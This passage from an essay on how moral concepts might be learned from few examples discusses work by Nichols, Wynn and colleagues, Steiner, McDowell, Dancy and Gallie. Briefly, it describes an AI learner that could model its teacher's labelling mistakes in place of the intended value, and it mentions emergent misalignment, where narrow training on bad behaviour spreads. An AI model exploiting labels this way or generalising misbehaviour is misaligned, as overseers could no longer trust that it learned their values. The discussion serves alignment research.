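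The size principle doesn't predict this result, because it helps a learner choose between wider and narrower rules only once the learner knows that the examples are about a rule. These children saw one action with no label, and the narrowest explanation was that this adult felt like doing it that way once. The children who objected seem to have inferred a much wider rule, that anyone using these objects should do the same. Schmidt and colleagues conclude that children have a natural tendency to see norms in deliberate actions. The tendency could itself be an overhypothesis, since by age three children have watched adults demonstrate the proper way to hold a spoon, put on shoes and wash their hands.

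The tendency was also modest. Even after a demonstration, children let the puppet carry on in most tasks, though some may have been too shy to object. The researchers also counted mild corrections such as "Like this!" as objections, which a child could offer just to be helpful. The children learned, at most, a convention about handling objects. The result is still useful evidence about few-shot learning, because a child who already expects a norm needs examples only to find out what the norm is.

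### Rules learned from feedback

Adults can learn even a meaningless rule about whom to save, though in *Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) they had 30 examples to learn from. In the task, kidnappers hold two groups of hostages, and the participant can save only one. Each group appeared as the face of a die, with silhouettes of people inside the dots. Both groups contained the same number of people, but one was spread over more dots. Some participants got the feedback "correct" whenever they saved the group with fewer dots, others whenever they saved the group with more, and a control group got no feedback.

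The 130 participants in the first experiment learned both rules about equally well and kept following them in 20 more rounds without feedback. Those who learned the "fewer dots" rule followed it 94% of the time while learning and 97% of the time afterwards.

In the second experiment, 240 new participants had the same training, but the two groups in the final 20 rounds differed in size. When the learned rule favoured the larger group, participants saved that group at least 96% of the time. When the rule favoured the smaller group, they still saved the larger one about two-thirds of the time. The paper describes this as a shift from a learned rule to maximizing benefit. The result doesn't show that rules in conflict with maximizing benefit are harder to learn, because participants learned their rule before any conflict arose. The rule also kept some influence. Participants who had received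 no feedback saved the larger group more often, 85 to 89% of the time, and among those trained on a conflicting rule, those who had followed it most consistently were the least likely to abandon it.

The size principle offers another explanation. Every training example involved equal numbers of people, so the examples fit both "always save the group with fewer dots" and the narrower rule "save the group with fewer dots when the numbers are equal". Participants who later saved the larger group may have learned the rule that the examples best supported. To find out whether people have trouble learning a rule that lets more people die, researchers would have to include unequal groups in the training.

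People can also learn from results which kind of moral reasoning to rely on. Maier, Cheung and Lieder (2025), in *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning*, gave 2,328 participants realistic dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and a comparison of costs and benefits favoured the other, then showed them the outcome of each choice. Over 13 choices, participants moved towards whichever approach had produced better consequences, and many seemed to learn about the approach in general. This resembles an overhypothesis, except that the evidence came from consequences and not from anyone's verdict on the act. Nichols gives such learning a smaller role, arguing that reinforcement can't explain moral judgment unless the learner can also represent rules, and that most parents tell their children what the rules are.

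### How the examples reach the learner

The theft calculation gives odds of 27 to 1 because it assumes that the three examples are drawn at random from everything the rule forbids. If the wide rule were correct, about two-thirds of such examples should be cases of allowing theft, so seeing none is evidence against it. But if a child happens to see three thefts and a parent calls each one wrong, the examples favour neither rule, because the parent would do the same under both.

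Everyday scolding probably falls between these extremes, since parents more easily notice what children do than what they fail to prevent. Suppose that, under the wide rule, parents commented on each kind of allowing a tenth as often as each kind of act. Three examples of theft would then favour the narrow rule by only 1.7 to 1. A learner who started at 10 to 1 against that rule would need 13 examples to overcome the prior, compared with three in the original calculation.

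According to May, Nichols relies on everyday experience and on recorded conversations with children, which suggest that adults mostly tell children what the children themselves should or shouldn't do. This supports the claim that children see few examples of people wrongly allowing harm, but it doesn't show how many they would see if the rule covered allowing harm. Researchers could estimate that number from rules that clearly do cover it, such as a rule that an older child must keep a toddler away from the stove. If parents often mention failures to prevent harm in such cases, children have good reason to treat silence about such failures elsewhere as evidence that a rule doesn't cover them.

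Learners can infer more from missing examples when a teacher has chosen the examples. A teacher who knows the rules and wants to be helpful will choose examples that show how far a rule extends, so if none come from a large class of cases, the learner can assume that class is probably exempt. Nichols uses similar reasoning to explain why people think they may do whatever no rule forbids. Mikhail holds that this assumption is part of an inborn moral grammar, but Nichols argues that children could infer it from the way adults teach, because a helpful teacher would have mentioned any other prohibitions that mattered.

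### Negligence, double effect and excuses

May doubts whether the account gives enough attention to rules with a wide scope. People often wrong each other without meaning to, through unpaid debts, unwashed dishes and forgotten birthdays. Nichols has a good answer to part of this objection. A narrow rule gives zero probability to any example outside it, so one such example refutes it. A boy whose parents scold him for letting the bath overflow learns at once that their rule against flooding the bathroom covers accidents too. He may also come to expect that other household rules cover carelessness, as participants in Ayars and Nichols's last study came to expect rules about accidents.

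Nativists reply that such examples don't teach the concept of negligence. A negligent person takes an unreasonable risk, and to recognise such a risk, a learner must compare what the person did with what else they could have done. A rule that punishes all accidents requires no such comparison, and the boy's scolding fits it as well as it fits a rule about carelessness. He could reject that rule if his parents forgave him when a pipe burst. But he would still have to learn how much care is enough, for instance whether he may leave the taps running while he answers the door. Possible standards of care differ in only a few cases, so the size principle only weakly favours one over another.

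Double effect raises a similar difficulty. The size principle can explain why a child would learn a rule against intended harm rather than a rule against all foreseen harm. But the narrow rule is too permissive. A driver who runs over a pedestrian rather than swerve and scratch his car foresees the death but doesn't intend it, so he doesn't break a rule against intended harm. His act is still wrong under the principle of double effect, because saving the paintwork doesn't outweigh a death. Nichols could answer that people learn to weigh side effects separately, perhaps from rules about recklessness, but they would then also have to learn how the rules fit together.

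Excuses and justifications, such as duress, mistake and self-defence, create the opposite problem, because the size principle makes exceptions too easy to infer. "Don't hit, except in self-defence" forbids fewer cases than "don't hit". If a girl never sees anyone get into trouble for self-defence, each scolding she sees for an ordinary blow slightly favours the rule with the exception. By the same logic, ten scoldings that all happen to fall on weekdays favour an exception for Sundays by almost 5 to 1. No sensible child would draw this conclusion, but the formula alone doesn't explain why.

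### Where the hypotheses come from

Part of the answer must be that children never consider an exception for Sundays, or think it very unlikely from the start. Every learner that uses the size principle needs a similar restriction. Partington and colleagues point out that if all logically possible rules began with equal probability, the best one would cover only the examples themselves.

One way to find better hypotheses is to ask what a rule is for. *Learning social rules* objects that people who infer a rule's scope only from examples can't tell whether the rule serves its purpose. A child who sees only men vote might correctly infer that the law lets only men vote. But someone who asks why people should have a vote at all will struggle to find a reason that applies only to men. May makes a related point about attitudes to gay people in the United States, which changed across age groups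 and religious denominations. Many people learned that a relative or friend they loved and respected was gay, and had to reconcile this with their disapproval of other gay people. They could see the inconsistency without new examples from an authority.

Nichols's theory also assumes that the learner already has concepts such as agent, intention, cause and wrong, and Nichols accepts that it doesn't explain how children acquire them. Nativists see this as a serious gap, because their own analysis of moral judgment relies heavily on these concepts. Nichols can reply, much as Cushman and Young do about trolley problems, that agents, intentions and causes belong to children's general understanding of people. This reply is less convincing for "wrong", which has fewer uses outside morality and other rules.

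Nativists add that they never claimed statistical learning of moral rules was impossible, only that it was an unlikely explanation of what children know and when they know it. Most of the experiments that support Nichols tested adults, who had already learned many rules. May suggests that artificial learners could provide further evidence, because if they failed to learn moral rules under the conditions that children face, that would count against the statistical account. Today's language models are a poor test of this because, like the adults in Nichols's experiments, they already have the relevant concepts after pretraining.

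## The view that examples only select a concept the learner already has

Adults and language models may need few examples because they already group cases as people do, and the examples only show them which grouping the teacher means. Steiner (2019) illustrates this idea with an ancient Roman in *How to get value learning and reference wrong*. With some gestures and broken Latin, you could get him to pick out horses, although a computer might need a very long program to recognise one. Potassium-40, a radioactive form of potassium, is physically much simpler, but you would have to teach him a lot about the world before he could recognise it.

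Steiner estimates that the word "equus" carries about a dozen bits of information. Twelve bits are enough to pick one item out of 4,096, so a learner with that many concepts could find the right one from 12 yes-or-no labels if each label ruled out half of the remaining concepts. This count doesn't depend on how complicated the concept is or how many cases it covers. But the learner must already have the concept, so fairness could be as quick to learn as theft for one learner and almost impossible for another.

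### How similarity turns two labels into a verdict

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, express this idea mathematically. Their learner has a fixed table, called a kernel, that lists how similar each action is to every other. It scores a new action by combining the scores it has for other actions, giving more weight to similar ones. Representational alignment is the degree to which two learners judge the same things to be similar, and Wynn and colleagues measure it by correlating the two learners' tables.

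Suppose the learner knows the scores y₁ and y₂ of two actions. Let a and b be the new action's similarity to each of them, and p their similarity to each other. If every action has a similarity of 1 to itself, the predicted score is

ŷ = [(a − bp)y₁ + (b − ap)y₂] / (1 − p²)

The terms containing p stop the learner from counting the same evidence twice when the two known actions are alike.

Ruth and Omar both learn that taking a stranger's wallet scores −1 (wrong) and buying a jacket scores +1 (fine). Both rate the similarity of these two acts at 0.2. They then judge a customer who keeps extra change that a cashier handed over by mistake. Ruth groups acts by whether somebody loses out against their will, so she rates keeping the change 0.8 similar to taking the wallet and 0.3 similar to buying the jacket. Omar groups acts by whether the owner handed the thing over, so he rates it 0.3 similar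 to taking the wallet and 0.8 similar to buying the jacket. Ruth's score for the customer is −0.625 and Omar's is +0.625, so the same labels have led them to opposite verdicts of equal strength.

Another example of theft would hardly help Omar. If he learns that shoplifting is wrong, gives it a similarity of 0.9 to taking the wallet and otherwise treats the two alike, his score for the customer falls only to 0.615. A case closer to his mistake, such as keeping a parcel meant for a neighbour, would help much more. If he learns instead that this is wrong, and gives it a similarity of 0.9 to keeping the change, 0.8 to buying the jacket and 0.3 to taking the wallet, his score drops to −0.52. So Omar can learn the concept, but unlike Ruth, he needs labels near the boundary.

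Wynn and colleagues also show, under simplifying assumptions, that mistakes about how similar a new case is to the known ones do more damage than equal mistakes about how similar the known cases are to each other. Suppose two wrong acts each have a similarity of 0.5 to a new act and 0.2 to each other, which gives the new act a score of −0.83. Overstating its similarity to both of them by 0.1 changes this score by 0.17, while overstating their similarity to each other by 0.1 changes it by 0.06.

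In more than 2,300 simulations, Wynn and colleagues gave learners a table of how similar actions were, based on invented morality scores, then scrambled some of it. Learners with better-aligned tables chose better actions and tried fewer before reliably picking the best one. Below a certain level of alignment, learners did worse than a standard method that ignores similarity and learns about each action separately, so badly wrong groupings can be worse than none. The simulations are weaker evidence that good groupings make learning fast, because the unscrambled table came from the same scores the learner was trying to learn.

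### Fifty actions and ten values

To test the idea on real judgments, Wynn and colleagues rewrote 50 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset as actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay a taxi driver. People recruited online judged the similarity of all 1,225 pairs. For each of ten values, 20 people also rated every action from 0 to 100. The learner's similarity tables came from 20 language models. Most were embedding models, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers so that related sentences get similar lists. The 20 models' alignment with people ranged from 0.06 to 0.40, so even the best model grouped the actions quite differently from how people did.

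In each run, the learner spent 1,000 rounds on 25 of the actions. In each round, it chose from ten of them and received roughly the average human rating of its choice. It then chose among the other 25 actions without feedback. The table shows how strongly a model's alignment correlated with the average rating of the new actions its learner chose. The right-hand column counts only similarities between familiar and new actions.

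| Value | Overall alignment | Alignment between familiar and new actions |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Integrity | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Loyalty | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Social status | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| Compassion | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Popularity | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Honesty | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| Fairness | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Enjoyability | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty | −0.24 | −0.06 |

For every value except difficulty, better-aligned models led to better choices, and the similarities between familiar and new actions mattered most, as the theory predicts. Better-aligned models might have had some other advantage, so Wynn and colleagues blended each model's table step by step with the human one. Performance improved for all the models, which makes it more likely that alignment itself helped.

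Fairness has the weakest correlation of the plainly moral values, but the correlation measures how much alignment helps, not how hard a value is to learn. When the learner used people's similarity judgments, it did better on fairness than on any other value. The new actions it chose had an average fairness rating of 85, and it chose an unfair one fewer than three times in 1,000 rounds. For compassion, the average was 58, and it chose actions rated below 50 about 410 times. These figures can't rank the concepts by difficulty either, because they depend on which actions were available. All 50 came from the justice category of ETHICS, which may contain few acts of great compassion.

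Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty was an exception because it depends on each rater's own abilities, so the average rating reflects no shared idea. Another of their results makes this doubtful, because it suggests that human groupings contain information about difficulty. When the learner used people's own similarity judgments, the new actions it chose had an average difficulty rating of 66, compared with 43 when its table reflected only the length of the descriptions. The better-aligned models may have agreed with people mainly about other features of the actions.

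The experiment provides little evidence about how much a good set of groupings reduces the number of labels a learner needs. Twenty-five actions and 1,000 rounds of feedback are far more than a handful of examples, and Wynn and colleagues did not vary the number of actions in the learning phase. Many of the actions also involve someone refusing or demanding something for a bad reason, so a learner could do well on new actions without learning anything it could apply to cruelty or broken promises.

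Similarity is also a poor guide near a concept's boundary. Suppose a learner knows only that it is fine to borrow a ladder from a neighbour who has lent you tools for years. If it rates borrowing the ladder after the neighbour refused yesterday as 0.95 similar, it will approve of that too, with a score of 0.95. To avoid this mistake, it must treat two almost identical stories as very different because of the refusal. The people in the experiment judged how similar the actions were in general, which may differ from how similar they are in fairness.

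Wynn and colleagues ran a version of the task with nine large language models, including GPT-4, and put earlier actions and their ratings in the prompt. Most of the models made less than one immoral choice per run on average, so alignment had little room to improve their results. The correlation between alignment and the average rating was only 0.1. Wynn and colleagues attribute this ceiling effect to the models' extensive training to match human preferences. The result is consistent with the selection view but can't confirm it, because models that choose well from the start don't need the examples to select anything.

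A model that rates things as people do may still group them differently. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that models matched people's ratings of language such as sarcasm and slang fairly well, but agreed with people much less about which sentences were alike. If the same is true of moral cases, high scores on moral benchmarks don't show that a model has the groupings the selection view requires.

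Researchers can also try to train those groupings into a model. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) describes a method that uses people's judgments of actions on ten dimensions. If these judgments place one action closer to a second than to a third, training pushes every layer of the model to do the same. The paper reports that the resulting safety generalizes. But because the similarities come from people's judgments, the training gives the model many moral judgments before it sees any new examples. The results therefore can't show whether a model would acquire suitable groupings without those judgments.

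### Moral categories inside language models

Better evidence on that question comes from models that have had only pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* examines seven such models and a further-trained version of each. It looks for care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, five categories from moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgment draws on several distinct concerns.

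The researchers gave each model about 200 short scenarios per category and averaged its internal activity. They subtracted its average activity for contrasting scenarios to get a direction in that activity for each category. To test these directions, they ran the models on Reddit posts that people had labelled by category, and measured how far the activity for each post lay along the relevant direction. If the direction for fairness matches what people mean by fairness, posts with that label should score higher than the comparison posts.

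They did so for all five categories in all seven pretrained models. The differences were modest, between 0.16 and 0.71 standard deviations, even at the network layer where each was largest. Authority was typically the most distinct category and loyalty the least. Further training had mixed effects. It made care more distinct in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, but all five categories less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B.

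To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers strengthened or weakened each one while the models answered a questionnaire about moral attitudes. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and category, the answers shifted steadily as expected. The directions can therefore influence what a model says about morality in general, though the questionnaire didn't test the model's verdicts on particular cases.

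Separate categories would help a learner work out what its examples have in common. When a boy eats his sister's share of the sweets, he is both unfair and unkind, and a learner that can't separate the two won't know which one the label refers to. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* compares such categories by the angles between their directions. Moral foundations theory groups care with fairness, because both protect individuals, and puts loyalty, authority and sanctity in another group, because they bind people into communities. If models follow this pattern, a model given only a few labels will confuse fairness with care more easily than with loyalty.

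These studies don't show whether a few labels would be enough. The directions in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* each came from about 200 scenarios. They also separate posts about fairness from posts about other things, whereas someone learning the concept has to separate fair acts from unfair ones. A more direct test would build a direction from three fair acts and three unfair ones, then check whether it sorts new acts correctly.

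### Inferring one value from another

A learner that knows people value their health can group a bout of flu with de Font-Reaulx's scorpion in the bedroom, although the two have little in common on the surface. He argues that human values have this kind of structure throughout, and proposes a formula for the value of an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is the value a person places on o for its own sake. Each Impact term is the difference o makes, according to the person's beliefs, to the expected value of some other outcome xᵢ.

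In his example, Miriam wants a flu vaccination because she wants to avoid flu. Suppose having flu is worth −100 to her and not having it is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. Being vaccinated is then worth 15 to her, even if she places no value on it for its own sake. Conversely, someone who sees Miriam get the vaccine can infer that she wants to avoid flu, and might then predict that she will keep away from a coughing colleague.

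According to de Font-Reaulx, the usual methods of learning values from behaviour miss this because they record how much a person values something but not why. Such a method might represent Miriam as finding vaccination rewarding in itself, which would reveal nothing about the colleague. He also thinks correlations between people's tastes are not enough. Spotify can use them to recommend an unfamiliar band, but there are no past cases from which to predict how people would feel about an unprecedented catastrophe.

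How much this helps with moral concepts depends on why people care about them. If people object to unfairness because it causes resentment, a learner that knows what they think of resentment can predict the objection. But if they also object to unfairness for its own sake, that part belongs in r(o), and the learner can't derive it from their other values. De Font-Reaulx's argument is also about what people want, and what they want may rest on a mistake. He leaves open whether an AI should help someone smoke if they want to only because they believe smoking is nearly harmless.

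### What the labels pick out

A learner can have the right concept and still select the wrong one. Steiner raised this worry in an earlier post, *Can few-shot learning teach AI right from wrong?* (2018). He considered an AI that first learns a model of the world without labels, then looks for what some labelled examples of good behaviour have in common and acts to produce more of it. Steiner thought the AI would learn the wrong thing, because the concept people mean is only one of many hypotheses that fit the examples about equally well.

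One of these hypotheses is "whatever this teacher would give as an example". It will fit at least as well as the intended concept, and better wherever the teacher makes mistakes. In Steiner's example, a realistic plastic strawberry could fool the teacher, so a learner that only predicts her labels has reason to count it as a strawberry. A learner that treats the examples as hints can reason that she chose only real strawberries, so plastic ones probably don't count. But this learner has to know who the teacher is and that she is trying to communicate something. Steiner realised that telling an AI which part of the world is the teacher raises the same problem as telling it what a strawberry is, and concluded that the AI would have to start with a model of people. Children have an advantage here, since by age 3 or 4 they can infer what someone likes from the flowers that person picks.

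*Alignment By Default* is somewhat more hopeful. It notes that neural networks trained only to predict often develop a simple internal representation of "tree", and suggests this is because the concept summarises whatever about a tree is relevant to things far away from it. The author gives a 70% chance that a broad class of such systems would develop a similarly simple representation of human values. A system that already had one could use it to predict people's labels, even rough ones.

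The labels could also be too good. With enough accurate data, the system would score better by modelling how people produce labels, including their mistakes. The labels therefore have to be good enough to point to human values but too noisy to reveal the labelling process, and the author admits that this middle ground may not exist. Even if the system did represent human values, the author gives only a 10 to 20% chance that training would make it use them. On this argument, a few rough labels might be safer than a very large and precise set.

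Researchers have since found five broad moral categories in pretrained models. This offers some support for the 70% estimate, though five categories are much less than human values as a whole. It also doesn't show which concept a set of labels would select. That concept could be much broader than the teacher intended. In emergent misalignment, for example, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways.

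The selection view also assumes that the teacher has a definite concept in mind, which Steiner came to doubt. People have no exact definition of a heap, and what they call one depends on the context. This doesn't bother them, because they don't expect heaps to have an essence. Steiner thinks people expect goodness to have one, even though what they call good depends on context in the same way. If he is right, a learner could group cases exactly as its teacher does and still find no single boundary that the labels mark.

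## The view that moral concepts have no simple boundary to learn

Several moral philosophers share Steiner's doubt that a word like "good" marks a single boundary. McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, traces the idea to Aristotle, who held that the best generalisations about how to behave are true only for the most part. McDowell argues that however carefully people turn their moral views into a code, cases will turn up in which following it mechanically strikes them as wrong. This can happen even if they haven't changed their minds, because no formula captured their views to begin with.

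McDowell's main example is kindness. Suppose a learner has worked out from a few examples that kindness means being gentle with other people's feelings. A boy is riding his sister's bicycle and will cry if she takes it back, but she needs it to get to work. The learner will conclude that a kind sister would let him keep riding. McDowell thinks a kind person also notices when one person's rights matter more than another's feelings, and noticing this is part of fairness. Since any two virtues can bear on the same situation, he concludes that nobody can fully have one virtue without having them all. If so, examples of kindness can't fully teach kindness unless they also teach fairness.

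McDowell sets a high standard by counting a trait as a virtue only if it never leads to wrong conduct. A learner that knew only about gentleness could still judge many cases correctly, and would make mistakes mainly where feelings and rights conflict.

### Thick concepts and the outsider

Philosophers call "cruel" a thick concept because it both describes and condemns an act, whereas "wrong" is a thin concept, which condemns an act but barely describes it. Thick concepts might seem easier to teach, since a learner could pick up the description from a few examples and add the disapproval afterwards. Non-cognitivists, who think that moral judgments express attitudes instead of reporting facts, believe that someone could master the descriptive part of a thick concept independently of the evaluation, as Croom explains in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein’s Rule-Following Considerations*.

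But the descriptive part of "cruel" is hard to write down. "Causes pain" fails because a nurse who gives an injection causes pain and isn't cruel, while a man who amuses himself by giving a dying patient false hope is cruel even if the patient feels better for a while. "For fun" fits both cases but leaves out the father who is cruel because he believes in strict discipline. "Causes needless suffering" sounds more promising, but deciding which suffering is needless takes a moral judgment.

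McDowell argued in 1981 that however many cruel acts we list in non-evaluative terms, those terms may offer no way of grouping just these acts together. An outsider who didn't see the point of calling things cruel could memorise the list and still not know how to apply the word to a new case. Simon Blackburn named this idea shapelessness, and Väyrynen discusses McDowell's passage in *Shapelessness in Context*. If the idea is true, a learner whose features are all non-evaluative is in the same position as the earlier learner that had no feature for the cashier's mistake, and more examples won't help it.

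Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it, and the strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone openly defend is that, for all we know, it may be true. He also distinguishes the claim that no non-evaluative pattern is part of the meaning of "cruel" from the claim that cruel acts share no such pattern. Only the second should worry someone learning from examples, because cruel acts can share a pattern that isn't part of the word's meaning.

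Shapelessness would not be unique to morality, either. Väyrynen points out that pains may have nothing in common with one another that we could state without psychological terms, and that the same may be true of beliefs. Children still learn to talk about both. So even if cruelty is shapeless, that alone is no reason to expect it to be harder to learn than pain, provided the learner starts with the right concepts.

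### Reasons that count the other way

Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts can't be taken apart must accept shapelessness, and with it a view called holism. Holists, the best known of whom is Jonathan Dancy, believe that a feature can count in favour of an act in one case and against it in another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), the fact that a remark is funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to, or no reason either way. Levine, in *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, recounts two of Dancy's examples. It is usually good to tell the truth, but it would be regrettable to willingly tell a Gestapo agent even the time. It is usually good to return what you borrowed, but not if you find out the lender stole it.

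Dancy is also a particularist, meaning he denies that morality rests on principles. He goes further than W. D. Ross, who in 1930 gave up on exceptionless principles about what to do overall but kept principles about what counts for or against an act. For Ross, the fact that an act shows gratitude always counts in its favour, even when something else matters more. Dancy rejects these principles too.

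This difference greatly affects how many examples a learner needs. Suppose that ten yes-or-no facts could bear on whether an act is wrong. If wrongness requires some set of these facts, as in the theft example, there are 1,024 possible rules. With the same error rate and risk as before (ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05), the formula from learning theory gives 100 examples. But if the effect of each fact can depend on all the others, each of the 1,024 combinations of facts could be wrong or permissible regardless of the verdicts on the rest, and a learner can do little better than memorise them. There are then 2^1,024 possible rules, and the formula gives 7,128 examples, about seven for each combination.

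Holism commits Dancy only to a weaker claim, that any reason could count differently in some possible case. Some reasons may never actually do so. A learner that expected reversals to be rare would need far fewer examples. Some reversals are also predictable. Someone who understands that we return borrowed things because they belong to the lender can work out, without a single example, that a stolen ladder should go back to its owner. The joke is harder to predict from a reason like this. The rule that a funny remark is worth making unless it would hurt somebody has exceptions, because some jokes are worth making even though they hurt, depending on who tells them and to whom.

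### The argument from learnability

In *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith appeal to learning to argue against particularism. They describe someone who hears that an action broke a promise and judges it wrong. The person judges it right after learning that breaking the promise was necessary to save a life, and wrong again after learning that many more people died as a result. Each change is due to a fact that anyone could state in ordinary descriptive terms.

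Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue from this dependence on descriptive facts that right acts must share a descriptive pattern, and that learners must be able to learn it. Their reason is that people meet a finite number of cases in which others call acts right or wrong, and then apply these words to new cases in ways that other speakers recognise as correct. They think people couldn't do this if right acts had nothing in common except being called right.

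The argument needs more than supervenience, the widely accepted idea that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. Supervenience guarantees only that a complete list of possible acts and their verdicts would contain no contradictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that both sides agree such a list is not a set of moral principles, because it is full of irrelevant detail and explains nothing. The list would also be useless to a learner, who would have to look up every new case. The argument from learning is stronger because it starts from the fact that old cases guide people in new ones.

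In *Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999), Dancy denies that learning from instances requires them to be similar in a way that only a believer in principles can accept. McDowell had already described how such learning might work. A teacher shows a pupil what to do in a few instances and talks about why, without stating a universal principle, and the pupil goes on to judge new cases. McDowell agrees that this is remarkable, but thinks it would be no less so if the pupil had discovered a hidden formula, because we would then have to explain how anyone could guess the right formula from so little. He thinks that the teaching changes which situations the pupil sees as alike, and that it works because teacher and pupil share a human nature and a way of life. He quotes Stanley Cavell, who held that people extend words to new contexts in the same way only because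 they share things like interests, a sense of humour and a sense of what is outrageous.

This answer doesn't remove the pattern, because if pupils reliably agree about new cases, something about those cases makes them agree. McDowell can accept this and add that only someone with human reactions can detect the pattern, or that nobody could state it without using moral words. Tsu goes further in *Shapelessness and predication*, concluding that Jackson, Pettit and Smith give no compelling reason to reject shapelessness.

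The pattern might also be too long for anyone to state. Berker, in *Particular Reasons*, describes particularists as insisting that no finite number of finite principles could account for all moral truths. A pattern that took a million words to write down would therefore refute them, and Väyrynen agrees that complexity alone does not amount to shapelessness. For few-shot learning, though, a very long pattern is almost as bad as none, because a learner without a bias needs more examples for each choice the rule's description adds. Jackson, Pettit and Smith start from the premise that people learn moral words from finitely many cases, but that number may be very large, since children hear these words for years.

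Language models predict people's moral verdicts well despite having had no human upbringing. This doesn't settle whether an outsider can find the pattern, because McDowell's outsider has to manage without evaluative terms, and the models learned from text in which people often call each other cruel and unfair. A better test would be to pretrain one model on ordinary text and another on text without its evaluative language, then show both the same labelled examples of cruelty. If the second model judged new cases just as well as the first, shapelessness would be much harder to believe.

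### A network trained on killing and letting die

Dancy suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. The philosopher Guarini explored this idea in the early 2010s with the Moral Case Classifier. The network had 24 units in its hidden layer, which was tiny even then, and it is now mainly of historical interest as an early attempt to test a claim in moral philosophy by training a machine.

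Every case involved two people, Jack and Jill, one of whom killed the other or allowed the other to die. The cases drew on six possible motives and eight possible consequences. Guarini fed each case to the network a phrase at a time and trained it to output 1 for permissible acts and −1 for impermissible ones. He used 59 cases for training and 267 for testing, but he also gave the network a verdict on the incomplete case as each new phrase was added. Some networks could not learn the task without these extra verdicts, and those that could took longer. The network therefore had more training than the figure of 59 suggests. Its training data included verdicts on the same act with and without a motive, which is the kind of comparison that a contrast set provides.

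After training, Guarini examined the network's internal representation of all 326 cases. The direction of greatest variation neatly separated the permissible cases from the impermissible ones. Nobody had specified which cases were alike, so the network had learned a set of similarities as a by-product of learning the verdicts. Guarini compares this with children, who also learn to see similarities that adults never state.

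Guarini then looked at a case that philosophers have tried to persuade people to reclassify. Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined that you wake up connected to a violinist who will die unless he uses your kidneys for nine months. She argued that if you may disconnect yourself, a woman pregnant from rape may have an abortion. Critics reply that you would only be letting the violinist die, while abortion is killing. Guarini trained the network to permit letting someone die to escape an imposed burden, but to forbid killing someone to escape one.

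One such killing landed on the impermissible side. Guarini argues that it can still be seen as more similar to the permissible cases, using Mahalanobis distance, a measure that accounts for how spread out each group is. Suppose a case lies 4 units from the centre of each of two groups, and the standard deviation is 4 units in the first group and 1 in the second. The case is then one standard deviation from the first group's centre and four from the second's, so it fits much better in the first. A learner can therefore give one verdict on a case even when its own similarities place that case closer to those with the opposite verdict. This may be what happens to people who feel the force of Thomson's analogy but don't change their minds.

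Guarini thinks that principles like Ross's describe the network better than Dancy's holism does. On this reading, the fact that an act is a killing always counts against it, but how much it counts depends on the rest of the case. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*, a related paper, says such principles should be "surveyable", meaning limited in length and complexity. The network is weak evidence about moral learning in general, however, because Guarini had already chosen the motives and consequences it could take as input. It therefore did not test shapelessness, which is a claim about whether anyone could find the right features in non-evaluative descriptions.

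### Concepts whose users disagree

The argument from learnability assumes that competent speakers mostly agree. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, describes concepts on which they don't. He imagines a sport like skittles, with no points or judges, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. All the teams admire the same earlier team and try to play as it did. One concentrates on the speed of its bowling and another on direction, and each has supporters who sincerely call it the true champion.

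Gallie's conditions for an essentially contested concept follow this example closely. The concept must credit somebody with an achievement that has several parts, and people must be able to rank those parts differently. What counts as the achievement must be open to changing unpredictably as circumstances change. Each side must know that others dispute its use of the word. All sides must accept the authority of the same original example, and it must be plausible that their competition helps to carry on what was good about it. Gallie uses these last two conditions to answer the objection that the supporters are merely confusing several concepts under one name.

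People who learn from the same example can still disagree. If the team that everyone admires bowled both fast and straight, a learner can tell from its success that speed and direction matter, but not how much each matters. The learner could not work this out from more teams that did both equally well. To learn how one group of supporters weighs the two, the learner would need to hear their verdict on a team that bowls fast but crooked, and another group would judge that team differently.

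Gallie's real examples are art, democracy, religious traditions and social justice. For social justice he finds only two competing descriptions, that people should get what they merit and that those who cooperate should all get what they need for a decent life. Few-shot learning might be easy here in one respect, because a single case in which merit and need conflict could reveal which description the teacher has in mind. But Gallie also holds that one proper use of a contested concept doesn't reliably show how the same person will use it next. If he is right, a learner could know whose concept it was learning and still be unable to predict that person's verdicts.

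Gallie doesn't extend the claim to morality as a whole. He writes that the central concepts of ethics seem, in everyday use, to have a single description that everyone acknowledges. This suggests that fairness in distributing goods should be harder to learn than a concept like theft, whereas McDowell's argument would apply to every moral concept. But Gallie gives no evidence about learners, and people who agree that theft is wrong can still disagree about the extra change.

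### Where the four views make different predictions

If moral structure is inborn, a machine should have trouble with distinctions that children find easy, such as the one between harm as a means and harm as a side effect, unless it has learned them from human text. Nichols's account implies that concepts whose rule is much narrower than its rivals should be easy for any learner with suitable features. On the selection view, the order of difficulty should differ between models, because it depends on which concepts each model acquired in pretraining. McDowell and Gallie give reasons to expect thick or contested concepts to stay hard for all models. It is therefore useful to test whether machines learn some moral concepts more easily than others.

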